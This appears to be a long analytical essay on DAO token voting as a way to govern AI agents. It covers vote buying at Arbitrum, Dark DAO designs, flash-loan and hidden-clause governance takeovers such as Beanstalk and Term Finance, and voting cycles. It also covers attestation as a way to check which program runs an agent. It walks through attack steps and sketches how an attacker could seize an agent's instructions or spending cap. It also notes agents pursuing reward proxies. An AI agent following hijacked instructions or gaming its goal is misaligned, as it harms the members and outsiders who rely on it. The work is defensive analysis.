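In the spring of 2025, Arbitrum's members elected three people to a committee to oversee OpCo, a new operating company. CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO* reports that a user called hitmonlee.eth paid LobbyFi 5 ether for 19.3 million votes and used them to support Joseph Schiarizzi. The tokens behind the votes were worth more than $6.5 million. CryptoSlate gives the price as about $10,000, although 5 ether was about $7,400 at the exchange rate it uses for the committee's pay. Even the higher figure is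 0.15% of the tokens' value, or 52 cents per thousand votes.

A committee member could earn about 66 ether in a year, including a possible bonus. Schiarizzi denied asking for the votes and called vote buying "underpriced and risky".

Several reports said or implied that the purchase succeeded. blocmates' *Arbitrum DAO Governance Faces Scrutiny Following Vote Delegation via LobbyFi* (2025) says it helped to secure Schiarizzi a seat, and dates it to 6 April. But the official record, Arbitrum DAO's *OpCo*, shows that voting closed on 3 April and that Schiarizzi came fourth:

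| Candidate | Votes (millions) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patrick McCorry | 54.59 | Elected |
| A.J. Warner | 50.21 | Elected |
| Frisson | 40.74 | Elected |
| Joseph Schiarizzi | 26.31 | Not elected |
| Pedro Breuer | 12.30 | Not elected |
| Marc Zeller | 7.41 | Not elected |

The purchase did not win Schiarizzi a seat, as the committee later appointed two other members. OpCo (2025) announced Breuer's appointment in May, and OpCo named Gavin Wang as the fifth and final member in June.

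Without the 19.3 million bought votes, Schiarizzi would have had about 7 million and finished sixth. If the election had been for five seats, the bought votes would have won Schiarizzi one. Overtaking Frisson would have taken about 14.4 million more votes. These would have cost less than 4 ether at the price hitmonlee.eth paid, but LobbyFi had no more to sell.

CryptoSlate reports that in an earlier sale, a buyer paid 0.0652 ether, less than $150, for 20.1 million Arbitrum votes. That is under one cent per thousand votes, compared with two cents in the calculation above. The sellers may not have expected the proposal to do any harm, so the sale doesn't prove that they would have accepted a 20% loss at that price. But holders who delegate to LobbyFi let it decide on each sale, and they don't need to read the proposal.

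### Bans, caps and open markets

According to CryptoRank, the Arbitrum Foundation, which supports the DAO, would not ban vote buying on its own authority and asked the members to discuss it. Some wanted to disqualify purchased votes, but most of the delegates quoted in *DAO Discussion* opposed a ban, arguing either that holders have a right to use their tokens as they like or that buyers would evade it. LobbyFi promised to publish how it had cast its votes, along with the buyer's payment transaction. A ban could replace these public sales with private ones that nobody could trace. However, even a published sale may reveal only the buyer's address and not whom the buyer works for.

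One group proposed capping the number of votes a single voter could give each candidate. With a cap of 10 million, LobbyFi would have had to spread its other 9.3 million votes over Schiarizzi's rivals. But a seller could avoid the cap by splitting its delegated votes between two addresses, and the cap proposed for Bittensor has the same weakness.

Another contributor wanted more vote buying. If anyone could easily sell votes, no single platform would control the supply, and if more people could buy them, competition would push up the price. The DAO could keep some of the profit. This would probably help when two rich parties want opposite results, but it would do little against a proposal that slightly harms thousands of small holders, because none of them has enough reason to bid. In that case, more sellers would only push the price down towards two cents per 1,000 votes, the price at which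 a holder could sensibly sell.

Other delegates preferred to pay holders for locking up their tokens or delegating them to active members. This would make LobbyFi's income less attractive and reduce its share of the votes.

The DAO also had to decide whether to keep a rule that let candidates in the committee election cast no more than a third of their votes for themselves. Entropy, a firm that advises the DAO, argued in *Updating the Code of Conduct & DAO's Procedures* that nobody could enforce this rule any longer. A candidate could send money to a new address and buy votes from there, which put candidates who obeyed the rule at a disadvantage. Entropy's proposal to drop the limit passed in July 2025 with 90.8% of the votes. It contained neither a ban on vote buying nor a cap, so the affair's main effect on the rules was to remove the limit on voting for oneself.

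Colebrander and Nave considered the danger to Arbitrum's treasury limited at the time. They cited an estimate that an attacker would need about 200 million votes to pass a harmful proposal reliably, while LobbyFi and Event Horizon together had about 26 million. They also counted on LobbyFi to refuse dangerous sales. That protection depends on one private team's judgement, and a competitor would not have to refuse the same sales.

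Elections are easier to influence than yes-or-no votes because voters split their votes among several candidates. Winning the third seat on the committee took about 41 million votes, a fifth of what an attack on the treasury would require. A vote on which of several AI models an agent uses would have the same weakness, and each supplier would have a commercial reason to bid for votes.

The prices at Arbitrum also undermine the restraint that premise 2 relies on. In Mara's group, the owner of the software company stood to lose $100,000 on 500,000 tokens by pushing through an instruction that favoured the company. Renting 500,000 votes at 0.15% of the tokens' value would cost about $770, and the company would lose nothing from the fall in the tokens' price. An agent that can make payments could rent votes too, for example to raise its own spending cap. The group could forbid this in the agent's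 permissions, but it might struggle to detect votes rented through an unfamiliar address.

### When the buyers are the victims

Opponents of a ban can also point to a case where bought votes arguably corrected an injustice. In April 2022, an attacker took $80 million from lending pools run by Rari Capital, which had merged with another project to form Tribe DAO. Colebrander and Nave recount that Tribe's members first voted to compensate the victims in full. The core team then cited legal risks and called a second vote, in which members narrowly reversed the decision.

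Two of the victims, Olympus DAO and Frax Finance, had lost about $21 million between them. They publicly offered Tribe's token holders around 10 cents per token, more than $9 million in total, to delegate their votes in favour of repayment. In September 2022, the token holders voted to repay everyone.

Olympus and Frax were protecting their own money, and the vote might have gone their way without the offer. But the victims had a large interest in the decision regardless of how many tokens they held, and paying for votes let them influence it. The method works only for victims with millions to spend, so a volunteer whom Mara's agent had treated unfairly could not have used it.

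The price came to $100 per thousand votes, about 190 times what hitmonlee.eth paid at Arbitrum. Repayment would come out of Tribe's own funds, so its holders had something definite to lose, and everyone knew that the vote would be close. Votes are cheapest when holders are inattentive, which is also when a harmful proposal has the best chance of passing.

### How a secret market would work

Buyers and sellers of votes usually have no reason to trust each other. If the buyer pays first, the seller may vote the other way, and if the seller votes first, the buyer may never pay. Public ballots solve only the buyer's problem, because the buyer can check how an address voted before paying its owner.

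They also expose the trade to the rest of the group. A Dark DAO would avoid this. Austgen and colleagues quote the original definition, "a decentralized cartel that buys on-chain votes opaquely", and built the first working prototype. In outline, such a market could work as follows:

1. A holder gives a program control of the key that signs their votes, but keeps the tokens.
2. The program runs inside protected hardware, a part of a computer chip that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read.
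3. A buyer deposits a payment and tells the program how to vote.
4. The program pays the holder only if the votes go as directed.

The public record would then show ordinary votes from unconnected addresses. The prototype used protected Intel hardware through the Oasis Sapphire blockchain and was designed for DAOs on Ethereum. Austgen and colleagues also built a version that was easier to use but kept participants' activity less secret.

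They do not consider Dark DAOs a present threat, because few DAOs are decentralised enough for a briber to need one. Their mathematical results link decentralisation to large-scale bribery, the only kind that can succeed when votes are dispersed. A briber who wins over a bloc with 51% of the votes needs nobody else, but if 100 independent holders have 1% each, the briber needs 51 of them to be sure of winning.

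Groups in which each vote is nearly worthless to its owner, where the two-cent calculation applies, used to have a strong practical defence because a buyer had to reach thousands of strangers without anyone raising the alarm. A Dark DAO would remove much of that defence by automating the deals. Wide ownership, which premise 3 asks for, therefore makes each vote cheaper to buy but the whole purchase harder to organise, and software is making it easier to organise.

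Colebrander and Nave found no sign of a Dark DAO at Arbitrum and rate the risk there as low. This is only modestly reassuring, because a successful Dark DAO would leave few signs.

### What secret ballots can prevent

Making ballots secret should discourage vote buying, because a buyer has little reason to pay a seller who can take the money and vote as they please. According to Austgen and colleagues, secrecy also reduces the pressure on members to follow influential ones.

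Arbitrum DAO announced that its committee election would use "shutterized" voting, a form of secret ballot in which software hides the votes until the election closes and then publishes them. This did not stop the sale to hitmonlee.eth. A buyer who waits a week can still check the result, and in this case there was no seller to check on, because LobbyFi already controlled the delegated votes and cast them itself.

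Temporary secrecy also had little visible effect on voters who were holding back until the end. Entropy's *Updating the Code of Conduct & DAO Procedures to Become Living Documents* (2026) reports that 51.83% of the votes in hidden elections arrived in the last 24 hours, compared with 41.59% in public ones. Entropy attributes part of the rise to a new voting schedule. It also suspects that well-connected delegates still knew more than others about how a vote was going, and proposes letting whoever runs each election choose between a hidden and a public ballot.

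A permanently secret ballot would be a better defence, mainly against buyers who pay people to cast their own votes in a certain way. It would work only if voters had no way to prove how they had voted, since a buyer could otherwise demand the proof. It would not stop a buyer who rents the right to cast the votes, as LobbyFi's customers do, or who controls the key that signs them, as a Dark DAO would.

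Secret voting would also make delegates less accountable. Holders can judge their delegates only if they can see how the delegates voted, and members of a group that governs an AI agent would want to know which delegates had approved an instruction that later caused harm. A group could publish delegates' votes and hide those of members who vote for themselves, but buyers could then still check how delegates voted, and delegates often have the most votes to sell.

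## Borrowed votes and hostile takeovers

Renting votes requires holders who are willing to rent them out. An attacker can instead borrow or buy the tokens, which works even in a group whose members would never sell a vote.

### A loan that lasts one transaction

Crypto lenders normally demand collateral from strangers. A flash loan needs none, because the borrower takes and repays it within a single blockchain transaction. The network carries out either all of a transaction's steps or none of them. If the borrower fails to repay the loan and its fee by the last step, the network rejects the whole transaction, as MakerDAO explains in *Maker DsChief 1.2 Governance Security Update Requires MKR Holder Actions* (2020). The lender cannot lose money to a default, so a person with almost no savings can borrow hundreds of millions of dollars for an instant.

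If a group counts votes by current balances, someone can borrow ten million tokens, vote with them and return them before anyone else can react. Premise 2 gives no protection here, because the borrower has no tokens left by the time the price falls. By contrast, a member who sells right after the snapshot had to buy tokens first and could have lost money while holding them.

In February 2020, researchers warned MakerDAO that anyone who obtained enough of its MKR tokens could steal $500 million in assets and create unlimited DAI, its dollar-pegged currency. At the time, MKR borrowed through flash loans counted as votes, as Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues recount in *SoK: Attacks on DAOs*, a survey of such incidents.

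That October, a project called BProtocol tried it. The team, which had been waiting for access to MakerDAO's price data, took a flash loan of ether, used it as collateral to borrow MKR, and voted for its own request. BProtocol's Velner told CoinDesk that the team had become "curious" about whether this was possible, and that the result would probably have been the same without the loan. MakerDAO also thought the vote might have passed anyway, but worried that a flash loan could be used to pass a harmful proposal. In *Executive Vote* (2020), it asked holders to lengthen the delay before execution from 12 to 72 hours, and in December it announced an update to its voting contract.

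### How Beanstalk lost $182 million

Beanstalk, which issued a dollar-pegged token on Ethereum, still had this weakness in 2022. People who deposited money received votes, and an emergency rule allowed a proposal with two-thirds of the votes to take effect after 24 hours. Post-mortems by two security firms, CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* and one from Halborn, together with the account in the survey, give this sequence:

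1. The attacker deposited some of Beanstalk's own tokens to gain the right to submit proposals.
2. The attacker submitted two proposals that would empty Beanstalk's contract, presenting them as a donation to Ukraine.
3. The attacker waited 24 hours.
4. On 17 April 2022, the attacker took flash loans worth about $1 billion, including 350 million DAI, and deposited the money in Beanstalk for a two-thirds majority.
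5. The attacker invoked the emergency rule, took the assets and repaid the loans.

The last two steps happened in one transaction. Beanstalk lost about $182 million and the attacker profited by about $76 million, so each dollar the attacker gained cost the victims about $2.40. An attacker deciding whether to go ahead considers only the profit.

The contract did what its code specified, but according to Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability*, the code was at fault for reading each voter's weight at execution instead of at an earlier checkpoint. The 24-hour wait therefore gave members time to read the proposals but no sign that a majority would support them, because the attacker borrowed the votes only at the end. In a statement reported by The Paypers, the project's leaders called the lack of a loan-resistant vote count "the fault that allowed the hacker to exploit Beanstalk".

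Omniscia had audited Beanstalk's code before the attack. It said the exploited code differed from the code it had checked, but Beanstalk's developers disputed its account, according to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*.

### What stops an instant loan

A snapshot defeats a flash loan by fixing voting weights at an earlier moment. The loan exists only inside one transaction, so the borrowed tokens carry no weight. A timelock doesn't prevent borrowed tokens from winning a vote, but it stops the attacker from collecting the proceeds in the same transaction and gives members time to cancel the result. Requiring voters to lock their tokens, even for a few minutes, also works because the borrower can't return them in time, so the loan fails.

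The snapshot's timing matters for slower attacks too. An audit of Snapshot X, an on-chain voting system, found that it recorded balances just before a member submitted a proposal. Only the proposer knew the timing in advance and could buy or borrow extra tokens for it. The corrected version records balances just before voting starts, which a group can set well after the proposal appears. The delay gives other members, but also attackers, time to acquire or delegate tokens.

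These defences are now standard advice, but not every project uses them. *Governance Takeovers*, a post by Blockaid, which sells protection against such attacks, lists a summer 2026 attack on a project called Unicly in which the attacker used a flash loan to borrow votes.

None of the three defences stops a patient buyer, who already has the tokens at the snapshot, can keep them in a lock and can wait for a timelock to end. The defences make the attack riskier, though, because the buyer loses money if the tokens' price falls in the meantime. An ordinary loan avoids that risk because the borrower owes tokens rather than dollars. It can last for days but requires collateral. In early 2022, the crypto entrepreneur Justin Sun allegedly borrowed a large amount of MKR to sway a MakerDAO vote. Sun returned the tokens without voting after others noticed.

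### Buyers who wait for members to look away

In February 2022, a token holder took control of Build Finance, a DAO that funded new crypto ventures. On 9 February, the holder proposed a change that would let them create new BUILD tokens, the group's own currency. Members raised the alarm in the chatroom and voted it down. The next day, the holder moved their tokens to a different wallet and submitted a second proposal. The members who defeated the first proposal probably had enough tokens to defeat this one too, but they didn't notice it, and it passed. The holder then created more than a billion BUILD tokens and exchanged them for the other currencies in public trading pools, taking about $470,000.

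The attacker of Synthetify, a project on the Solana blockchain, first tested for this kind of inattention by submitting more than 20 spam proposals over two months in 2023. Each was open for seven days, and nobody else voted on any of them. The attacker then submitted a proposal with hidden code to withdraw the group's funds, and it passed unopposed. A longer voting period would not have helped, because the members had stopped looking at proposals.

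Attentive members can still lose to someone with more tokens. Indexed Finance, a portfolio manager that had lost most of its users after a hack, faced two takeover attempts in November 2023. Members narrowly outvoted the first attacker, then proposed moving the remaining assets to a contract that nobody could open. A second attacker bought enough tokens to win a vote on a rival proposal, but only after the snapshot that determined who could vote on the members' proposal. The attacker risked getting nothing, and the members didn't want to destroy the assets, so they negotiated. The attacker withdrew in return for about $10,000.

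### A proposal whose code changed after the vote

At Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, the attacker deceived voters rather than buying a majority. Web3 is Going Just Great's *Tornado Cash DAO suffers hostile takeover* describes a proposal ostensibly meant to penalise network participants who cheated. It closely resembled one that members had already accepted, and they approved it too.

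But the proposal's contract also had a function that let its author, the attacker, destroy it. In May 2023, the attacker did so and replaced it with code that created 1.2 million votes. Legitimate voters had about 700,000, so the attacker could now decide every vote.

According to The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023), the attacker stole 483,000 of the group's TORN tokens and swapped most of them for 485 ether, worth about $890,000. The token's price fell by more than 30%. The members regained control because the attacker then proposed returning it, and they approved the proposal on 26 May by 517,000 votes to none.

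A snapshot and a correct count would not have prevented this, since the members approved one program and the blockchain ran another. The same trick could work on an AI agent. If Mara's group approved new instructions by voting for a link to a document, whoever controlled the document could rewrite it after the vote. Members could detect the switch if the proposal included the full text, or a digital fingerprint that changes whenever the text does.

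### Compound's disputed majority

Proposal 289 at Compound, the lending service, asked the DAO to put 499,000 of its COMP tokens, worth about $24 million or 5% of the treasury, into an investment product called goldCOMP for a year. The product came from a group known as the Golden Boys, linked to a large holder who uses the name Humpy. The proposal involved no hidden code, and it passed in July 2024 by 682,191 votes to 633,636.

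The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* reports that Compound's security adviser, Michael Lewellen, had linked the plan to accounts that were buying up COMP on the open market. Only 57 addresses voted, according to Rekt's *The Humpy Dance*. At the COMP price implied by the proposal, the winning margin of 48,555 votes was worth about $2.3 million, a tenth of the proposal's $24 million. But the winning side voted with tokens worth about $33 million, so unlike Beanstalk's attacker, they would have had a lot to lose if the investment had damaged Compound.

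Supporters could say that they had bought tokens, voted and won, which is how the system is supposed to work. Opponents could answer that the treasury belonged to every holder, while the proposal gave the Golden Boys' keyholders significant control over part of it. Feichtinger and colleagues consider it an attack when a majority takes the treasury for itself, even if it follows every rule, but not when a majority divides the treasury among all holders in proportion to their tokens, as DigixDAO's members did when they dissolved their group. This distinction does not settle whether Proposal 289 was an attack, because the proposal promised a return to COMP holders while giving one faction control of the money.

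The timelock gave the two sides time to reach a deal before the proposal took effect. Humpy cancelled the proposal, and Compound agreed to a product that would pay 30% of its reserves to people who lock up COMP, according to The Defiant. Compound's team had been ready to use its own keys to install a new voting contract that removed the proposer's power. COMP's price rose 6.2% in a day, though investors could have been welcoming either the cancellation or the promised payments.

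### Twenty-eight attacks and incidents

Feichtinger and colleagues sort 28 attacks and incidents up to 2024 into four categories:

| Category | How the attacker influences the result | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Bribing | Pays for votes without acquiring the tokens | 4 |
| Token control | Buys, borrows or already holds enough tokens | 14 |
| Human-computer interaction | Misleads voters, or exploits their habits or the websites they use | 9 |
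| Code and protocol vulnerability | Exploits a flaw in the voting contracts or a connected program | 9 |

The figures add up to 36 because eight incidents used more than one method. Beanstalk's attacker, for example, borrowed votes and disguised the proposal. Half of the incidents involved control of tokens, which code audits rarely examine.

The counts include failed attempts and apparent accidents, so they do not measure how often attacks succeed. The exchange Binance, for example, delegated its customers' Uniswap tokens in what it called a mistake. The researchers found the cases by searching the web and asking experts, so the counts leave out attacks that nobody reported.

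They also measured how exposed 26 DAOs were in March 2024. On average, only 5% of a DAO's tokens were used to vote. In six DAOs, at least one address held more tokens than all members had delegated combined, so its owner could have won a majority by delegating them. But only two of the 26 had more tokens for sale on Uniswap than were usually used to vote, which suggests that a buyer would have struggled to take over most of these DAOs through that exchange alone. The figures leave out company-run exchanges such as Binance and Bybit, where an attacker bought enough votes to rob BonkDAO two years later.

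### The takeovers of 2026

Blockaid counted at least seven governance takeovers between 9 June and 6 August 2026, with losses of about $22 million, and more followed. In several cases the votes cost a tiny fraction of what they controlled:

| Project | Month in 2026 | Approximate cost of the votes | Approximate amount taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| BonkDAO | July | $4.4 million | $20 million |
| BarnBridge | July | $600 | $777,000 |
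| Term Finance | August | $1,200 | $8.5 million |
| Neutron | September | $20,200 | $1.8 million |

BonkDAO, which manages a fund for a joke currency on Solana, required votes from only 1% of all tokens. An attacker's proposal promised to reward people who voted Yes, but a hidden clause transferred the fund to the attacker. Halborn reports that the vote was open for six days and that the attacker cast 99.878% of the votes. The proposal took effect immediately because there was no timelock.

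Term Finance, a lending service, had a seven-day timelock and let its depositors veto proposals, but neither stopped the theft, as The Block's *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million* (2026) points out. In *Term Finance*, Sawinyh (2026) reconstructed the attack from blockchain records within hours. The proposal's first action set the delay to zero, and the rest emptied the largest vault in the same transaction. A timelock offers little protection if a proposal can switch it off without waiting. Anyone could have read the proposal's actions during the six days before execution, but the attacker cast the only vote.

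Accounts of how the attacker won that vote differ. Sawinyh calculated that the attacker owned 0.017% of the main vault's shares, and concluded that no majority had been necessary. But BlockSec, a security firm, found that shares carried votes only after their owners exchanged them for a separate voting token. Anmol (2026) reports in *Term Labs $8.5M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)* that almost nobody had done so, and that a deposit of half an ether was therefore enough for a majority. Both calculations can be correct, because Sawinyh's includes shares that carried no votes.

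Neutron, a blockchain whose developers had moved it to maintenance in June, passed a proposal titled "AI Agent Takeover". *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack* (Toon, 2026) describes an ordinary purchase of votes and no AI agent. The attacker gained control of two applications with about $9.5 million in assets. According to Whale Alert's *Cosmos Hub resumes after 24-hour outage following attacker stake* (2026), the attacker locked up the tokens 12 minutes before a fast-track vote closed. The attacker had spent only about $20,200 and expected to gain millions, so the lock-up was not a deterrent.

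Operators stopped the attacker from getting away with most of the money by pausing Neutron and then the neighbouring Cosmos Hub blockchain, which stayed offline for more than 24 hours. White, in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*, reports that they also moved the attacker's remaining funds on Cosmos Hub to a shared account. As with The DAO ten years earlier, people acting outside the vote rescued the funds, and the rescue interrupted service for everyone else on the network.

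Some groups responded in time. In March 2026, an attacker spent about $1,800 on votes at the lending service Moonwell and put more than $1 million at risk. The proposal quickly reached quorum, but other holders then voted, and at one point 68% of the votes were against it, according to Web3 is Going Just Great's *Moonwell faces $1 million governance attack*. Members still worried that the attacker was saving votes for the last minute. Hypernative's *The Bonk DAO Governance Drain* (2026) says members of another project, Reserve, rejected a near-copy of the BonkDAO proposal within 24 hours. Hypernative sells the monitoring service involved, so it has a reason to advertise this success.

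Warning signs can be visible years before a takeover. In the 2024 data on 26 DAOs, three addresses at the lending service Hifi Finance each held more tokens than members had delegated, and the DAO had no guardian who could cancel a proposal. In October 2026, a last-minute vote gave an attacker control, and about $1 million in collateral moved, according to EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control*. Nothing connects those three addresses to the attack, but public data already showed that a majority would cost little.

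Premise 5 is therefore false for many small or neglected groups. The record is weaker evidence against it for the largest DAOs, where a majority costs far more. But a project can become neglected while its contracts still control other people's money, and its votes become cheaper as its token loses value.

### When buying control pays

Buying votes is profitable if

*V* > *C* − *R*,

where *V* is what control is worth to the attacker, *C* is the cost of buying the tokens, including fees, and *R* is what the attacker gets from selling them afterwards.

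Suppose a DAO has 100 million tokens worth $1 each, and holders of 10% of the tokens usually vote. An attacker needs slightly more than 10 million tokens to outvote them all. Buying that many pushes up the price, so they cost $12 million in total. The attack then lowers the token's price, so the attacker can resell the tokens for only $5 million. The net cost is $7 million, so the attack is profitable if control is worth more than that.

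A good chance of defeat makes attacks less attractive. Suppose members stop half of all attempts, and the attacker can resell the tokens for $10 million after a failed attempt because the damage never happened. The average net cost falls to $4.5 million, but the attacker wins control only half the time, so control must now be worth more than $9 million for the attack to be profitable on average. If 30% of tokens voted instead of 10%, the attacker would also need about three times as many tokens.

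The size of the treasury is only a rough guide to *V*. Feichtinger and colleagues recommend leaving out the group's own tokens, because their price is likely to collapse after an attack. BonkDAO's treasury was in its own token, and Halborn reports that the attacker moved only about $188,000 worth to an exchange to try to cash out. The $20 million is therefore an estimate of what the attacker took rather than what they could spend.

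Groups can also reduce *V* by limiting what one proposal can do, for example by capping the payment or not letting an ordinary vote authorize new tokens. These limits work only if an attacker can't remove them in an earlier vote that nobody notices.

### Why an agent can be worth more than its treasury

An attacker who takes control of an AI agent can keep profiting from what it does, whereas a thief can empty a treasury only once. Suppose an attacker spends $1 million on 900,000 tokens in Mara's group, slightly more than the 860,000 votes cast on the spending cap, and later resells them for $500,000. At the new cap of $50,000 a month, the grant agent's payments would cover the $500,000 loss in ten months. The attacker could also use the majority to raise the cap or to transfer control of the agent to a private address, after which the attacker would no longer need the tokens.

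The agent's permissions may be worth more to an attacker than its budget. The BarnBridge attack involved no AI, but it exploited permissions in this way. Years earlier, users had allowed BarnBridge's contracts to move money from their wallets, and many had never revoked that permission. The attacker used a $600 voting position to replace one of the contracts, then took about $777,000 from roughly 50 wallets. An AI agent could accumulate similar permissions. If volunteers let the grant agent edit their code, an attacker who controlled its instructions could insert security flaws into software used by people who had never heard of the DAO.

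An agent can also make the attack cheaper. In the example with 100 million tokens, the attacker lost $7 million mainly because the damage to the DAO reduced the token's price. If the attacker used the agent to harm outsiders instead, investors might not notice or care, so the attacker might be able to resell the tokens for $11 million. The attack would then be profitable if control was worth more than $1 million.

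None of the takeovers described here captured an AI agent, so applying the evidence from DAOs to agents is an inference. An agent might also be harder to exploit than a treasury, because the people who run it could refuse to carry out the vote or switch the agent off, and a slow theft has to stay hidden for longer. The attacker in Mara's group would need ten months of misdirected grants to recover the cost of the votes, whereas BonkDAO's attacker got control of the fund six days after submitting the proposal.

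## What it takes for a vote to set an agent's goals

Premise 6 of the argument for token voting is that the results bind the agent. Suppose Mara's group has solved every problem described so far: many people own its tokens, they all vote, and nobody buys, borrows or rents a majority. The grant agent still won't do what they want unless their votes add up to a coherent goal and somebody turns that goal into instructions or training without distorting it. The updated instructions or retrained model must then reach the computer that runs the agent in time to matter.

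### Majorities that go round in a circle

The group wants to give the agent one top priority. The candidates are security repairs (A), new features (B) and manuals for beginners (C), and the holders fall into three blocs:

| Share of tokens | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A | B | C |
| 35% | B | C | A |
| 25% | C | A | B |

Security repairs beat new features by 65 to 35, because the blocs with 40% and 25% of the votes both rank them higher. New features beat manuals by 75 to 25, yet manuals beat security repairs by 60 to 40. The three results form a cycle, so whichever priority the group adopts, at least 60% of the votes would favour replacing it. Condorcet described such cycles in 1785, in the same work as the jury theorem.

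The order of the votes therefore decides the result. If members first choose between A and B and then put the winner against C, C wins. Starting with B against C leads to A, and starting with C against A leads to B. The option that enters last always wins, so whoever schedules the votes can choose the agent's priority without voting, a power political scientists call agenda control.

Voters who look ahead to later rounds can change the winner. Under the first schedule, the 40% bloc could vote for B over A in the opening round, and B would then beat C, the option that bloc likes least. But if every bloc looks ahead like this, the winner still depends on the schedule. B wins instead of C under the first schedule, C instead of A under the second, and A instead of B under the third.

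If all three options go on a single ballot, the winner can still depend on the counting rule, so whoever picks the rule has the power that the scheduler had. If each token counts only for its owner's first choice, security repairs win with 40%, although 60% prefer manuals to repairs. If a first choice earns two points per token and a second choice earns one, new features win.

Most DAOs vote for or against one change at a time. Mara's group could switch from security repairs to manuals, then to new features, then back to security repairs, each time with what looked like a clear mandate. Only people with 100,000 votes can open a formal vote there, so they would decide when the switching stopped.

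Cycles cannot arise when the options lie on a scale and every voter prefers the amounts closest to their own favourite. Suppose the same three blocs want monthly spending caps of $20,000, $50,000 and $80,000. The middle figure beats the lower one by 60 to 40 and the higher one by 75 to 25, so it wins whatever order the votes are held in. Token votes are therefore more reliable for setting an agent's limits than for setting its goals. It is hard to tell how often DAOs run into cycles, because For-or-Against ballots don't record how voters rank the alternatives.

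Separate votes can also contradict each other without any cycle. Suppose the group votes on whether the agent should award more grants, check applicants more thoroughly, and keep its current computing budget. The 40% bloc wants more grants and more checks and would raise the budget to pay for them. The 35% bloc wants more grants on the same budget, without extra checks. The 25% bloc wants extra checks on the same budget, without more grants. All three measures pass, with 75%, 65% and 60% of the vote, although no bloc wanted all three together. The agent cannot carry them all out, so it or its operator will have to decide which one to neglect.

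### What "maximise treasury growth" leaves open

A coherent goal can still settle very little. Suppose a group resolves that its agent should "maximise treasury growth". The resolution doesn't specify whether to measure growth in dollars or the group's own tokens and over a month or ten years, or how much risk of losing everything is acceptable. It also leaves open whether the agent may borrow, mislead customers or raise fees for people who cannot easily leave.

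The agent could even satisfy the resolution without earning anything. Suppose the treasury holds $1 million in cash and two million of the group's tokens, worth $1 each. The agent spends $200,000 on more of the tokens at an average price of $1.10, which pushes the price up to $1.20. At that price the treasury is worth about $3.4 million, up 14% from $3 million, but the group could not sell its tokens without driving the price back down.

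A human treasurer would probably understand that members didn't mean this. Allen and colleagues argue that human economic life relies on unwritten and loosely specified rules, which AI agents may not follow. They add that training rewards often fail to capture what the designers intended. Xia and colleagues warn that agents rewarded in tokens may pursue quick returns that harm the community in the long term, and that people would find this hard to detect and correct in real time.

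A capable language model may well guess what the token holders meant, since it has learned from human writing. But then the company that trained the model, rather than the token holders, has filled the gaps in the resolution. If a developer instead expands the resolution into ten pages of instructions, the developer makes most of the decisions. The token holders could vote on all ten pages, but few would have reason to read them.

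A vote can also shape an agent's conduct through training. In Constitutional AI, people write a list of principles, and an AI system judges the model's answers against them during training. Anthropic publishes its list and uses the method as a key part of training its models. In the Collective Constitutional AI project, members of the public suggested principles and voted on them. Allen and colleagues report that a model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on a standard list.

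This is good evidence that a vote can influence how a model behaves. But lower average bias doesn't show how reliably the model follows any particular principle, and an agent has many chances to violate one. If an agent follows a principle at 99% of the steps where it applies, and violations are independent, it has only a 37% chance of completing 100 such steps without a violation. So a group that votes on principles would also need to test the finished agent on long tasks like the ones it will perform.

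Some training decisions suit a vote better than others. Allen and colleagues judge that the text used in a large model's initial training is too vast for meaningful public input, so members could contribute more to the later stages that adjust its behaviour. Details of the model's internal design are a matter for specialists. Members could help decide which safety tests a model must pass before release, though they would need technical advice.

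OpenAI funded experiments in deciding collectively how AI models should behave. The experiments ran into shifting public opinion, unrepresentative participants and polarised questions. Large AI companies have explored such methods but not really adopted them, and Allen and colleagues see little incentive for the companies to give up control.

### Who can change the running agent

Once the group has agreed on a text, someone has to install it. Several parties may control different parts of the same agent:

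- The company that supplies the model can alter or withdraw it, unless the group runs an openly available model itself.
- Whoever has the password to the server can edit the instructions, restart the agent or shut it down.
- Whoever has the key to the agent's digital wallet can spend its money, whatever the agent decides.
- Token holders control the smart contracts that recognise their votes.

On a blockchain, a vote can change a program directly. Allen and colleagues conclude that "this link is broken" for AI models that run elsewhere. An operator who dislikes a result could refuse to install it, or install it with an extra sentence that nobody else sees. Members could detect this only from the agent's behaviour.

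Code attestation could expose such a switch. It uses the same kind of protected hardware as the Dark DAO prototype:

1. The group approves a program and publishes its digital fingerprint.
2. The operator loads the program into the protected part of a chip.
3. The chip calculates the fingerprint of what it has loaded and signs it with a built-in key.
4. Anyone can check the signature and compare the two fingerprints.

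A smart contract could then release the agent's budget only to a program with the approved fingerprint. Allen and colleagues note that the hardware already helps to assemble nearly half of Ethereum's blocks, the batches of transactions added to the ledger. Autonomous agents built around it are more of an aspiration. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes agents that would use the hardware to prove that they run the expected code on a genuine device and have not exposed their private keys, but the paper presents a design rather than a working system.

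Attestation shows only that a certain program ran, so it is useful only to people who know what that program does. If the agent's maker keeps the code secret, members learn only that an unknown program ran without interference. Members must also trust the chip's manufacturer not to have kept a copy of the built-in key. If the agent's software sends each task to a model on the supplier's own servers, the fingerprint covers the software but not the model. Even with the approved model and instructions, an agent can still misread the instructions.

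Cryptographic proofs can replace some of this trust in hardware. They can show that a particular model produced a given answer, but Allen and colleagues call the systems that do this for large language models "early-stage infrastructure", and the proofs take a lot of computation for long texts. Proving that code is safe also doesn't establish that the agent is running that code now. One proposal is to have an AI auditor read secret code inside protected hardware and publish a score. It is still unclear whether such an auditor could withstand code written to fool it.

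Votes on training are even harder to enforce. In one proposed scheme, developers would lock up tokens and lose them if they failed to prove that they had trained a model as the group decided. Current methods for proving this are far from adequate for the most advanced models, and Allen and colleagues write that governance decisions cannot be enforced until the methods improve. Modulus Labs and Giza, two projects exploring DAOs for AI networks, limit the DAOs to technical settings and do not let them govern the models.

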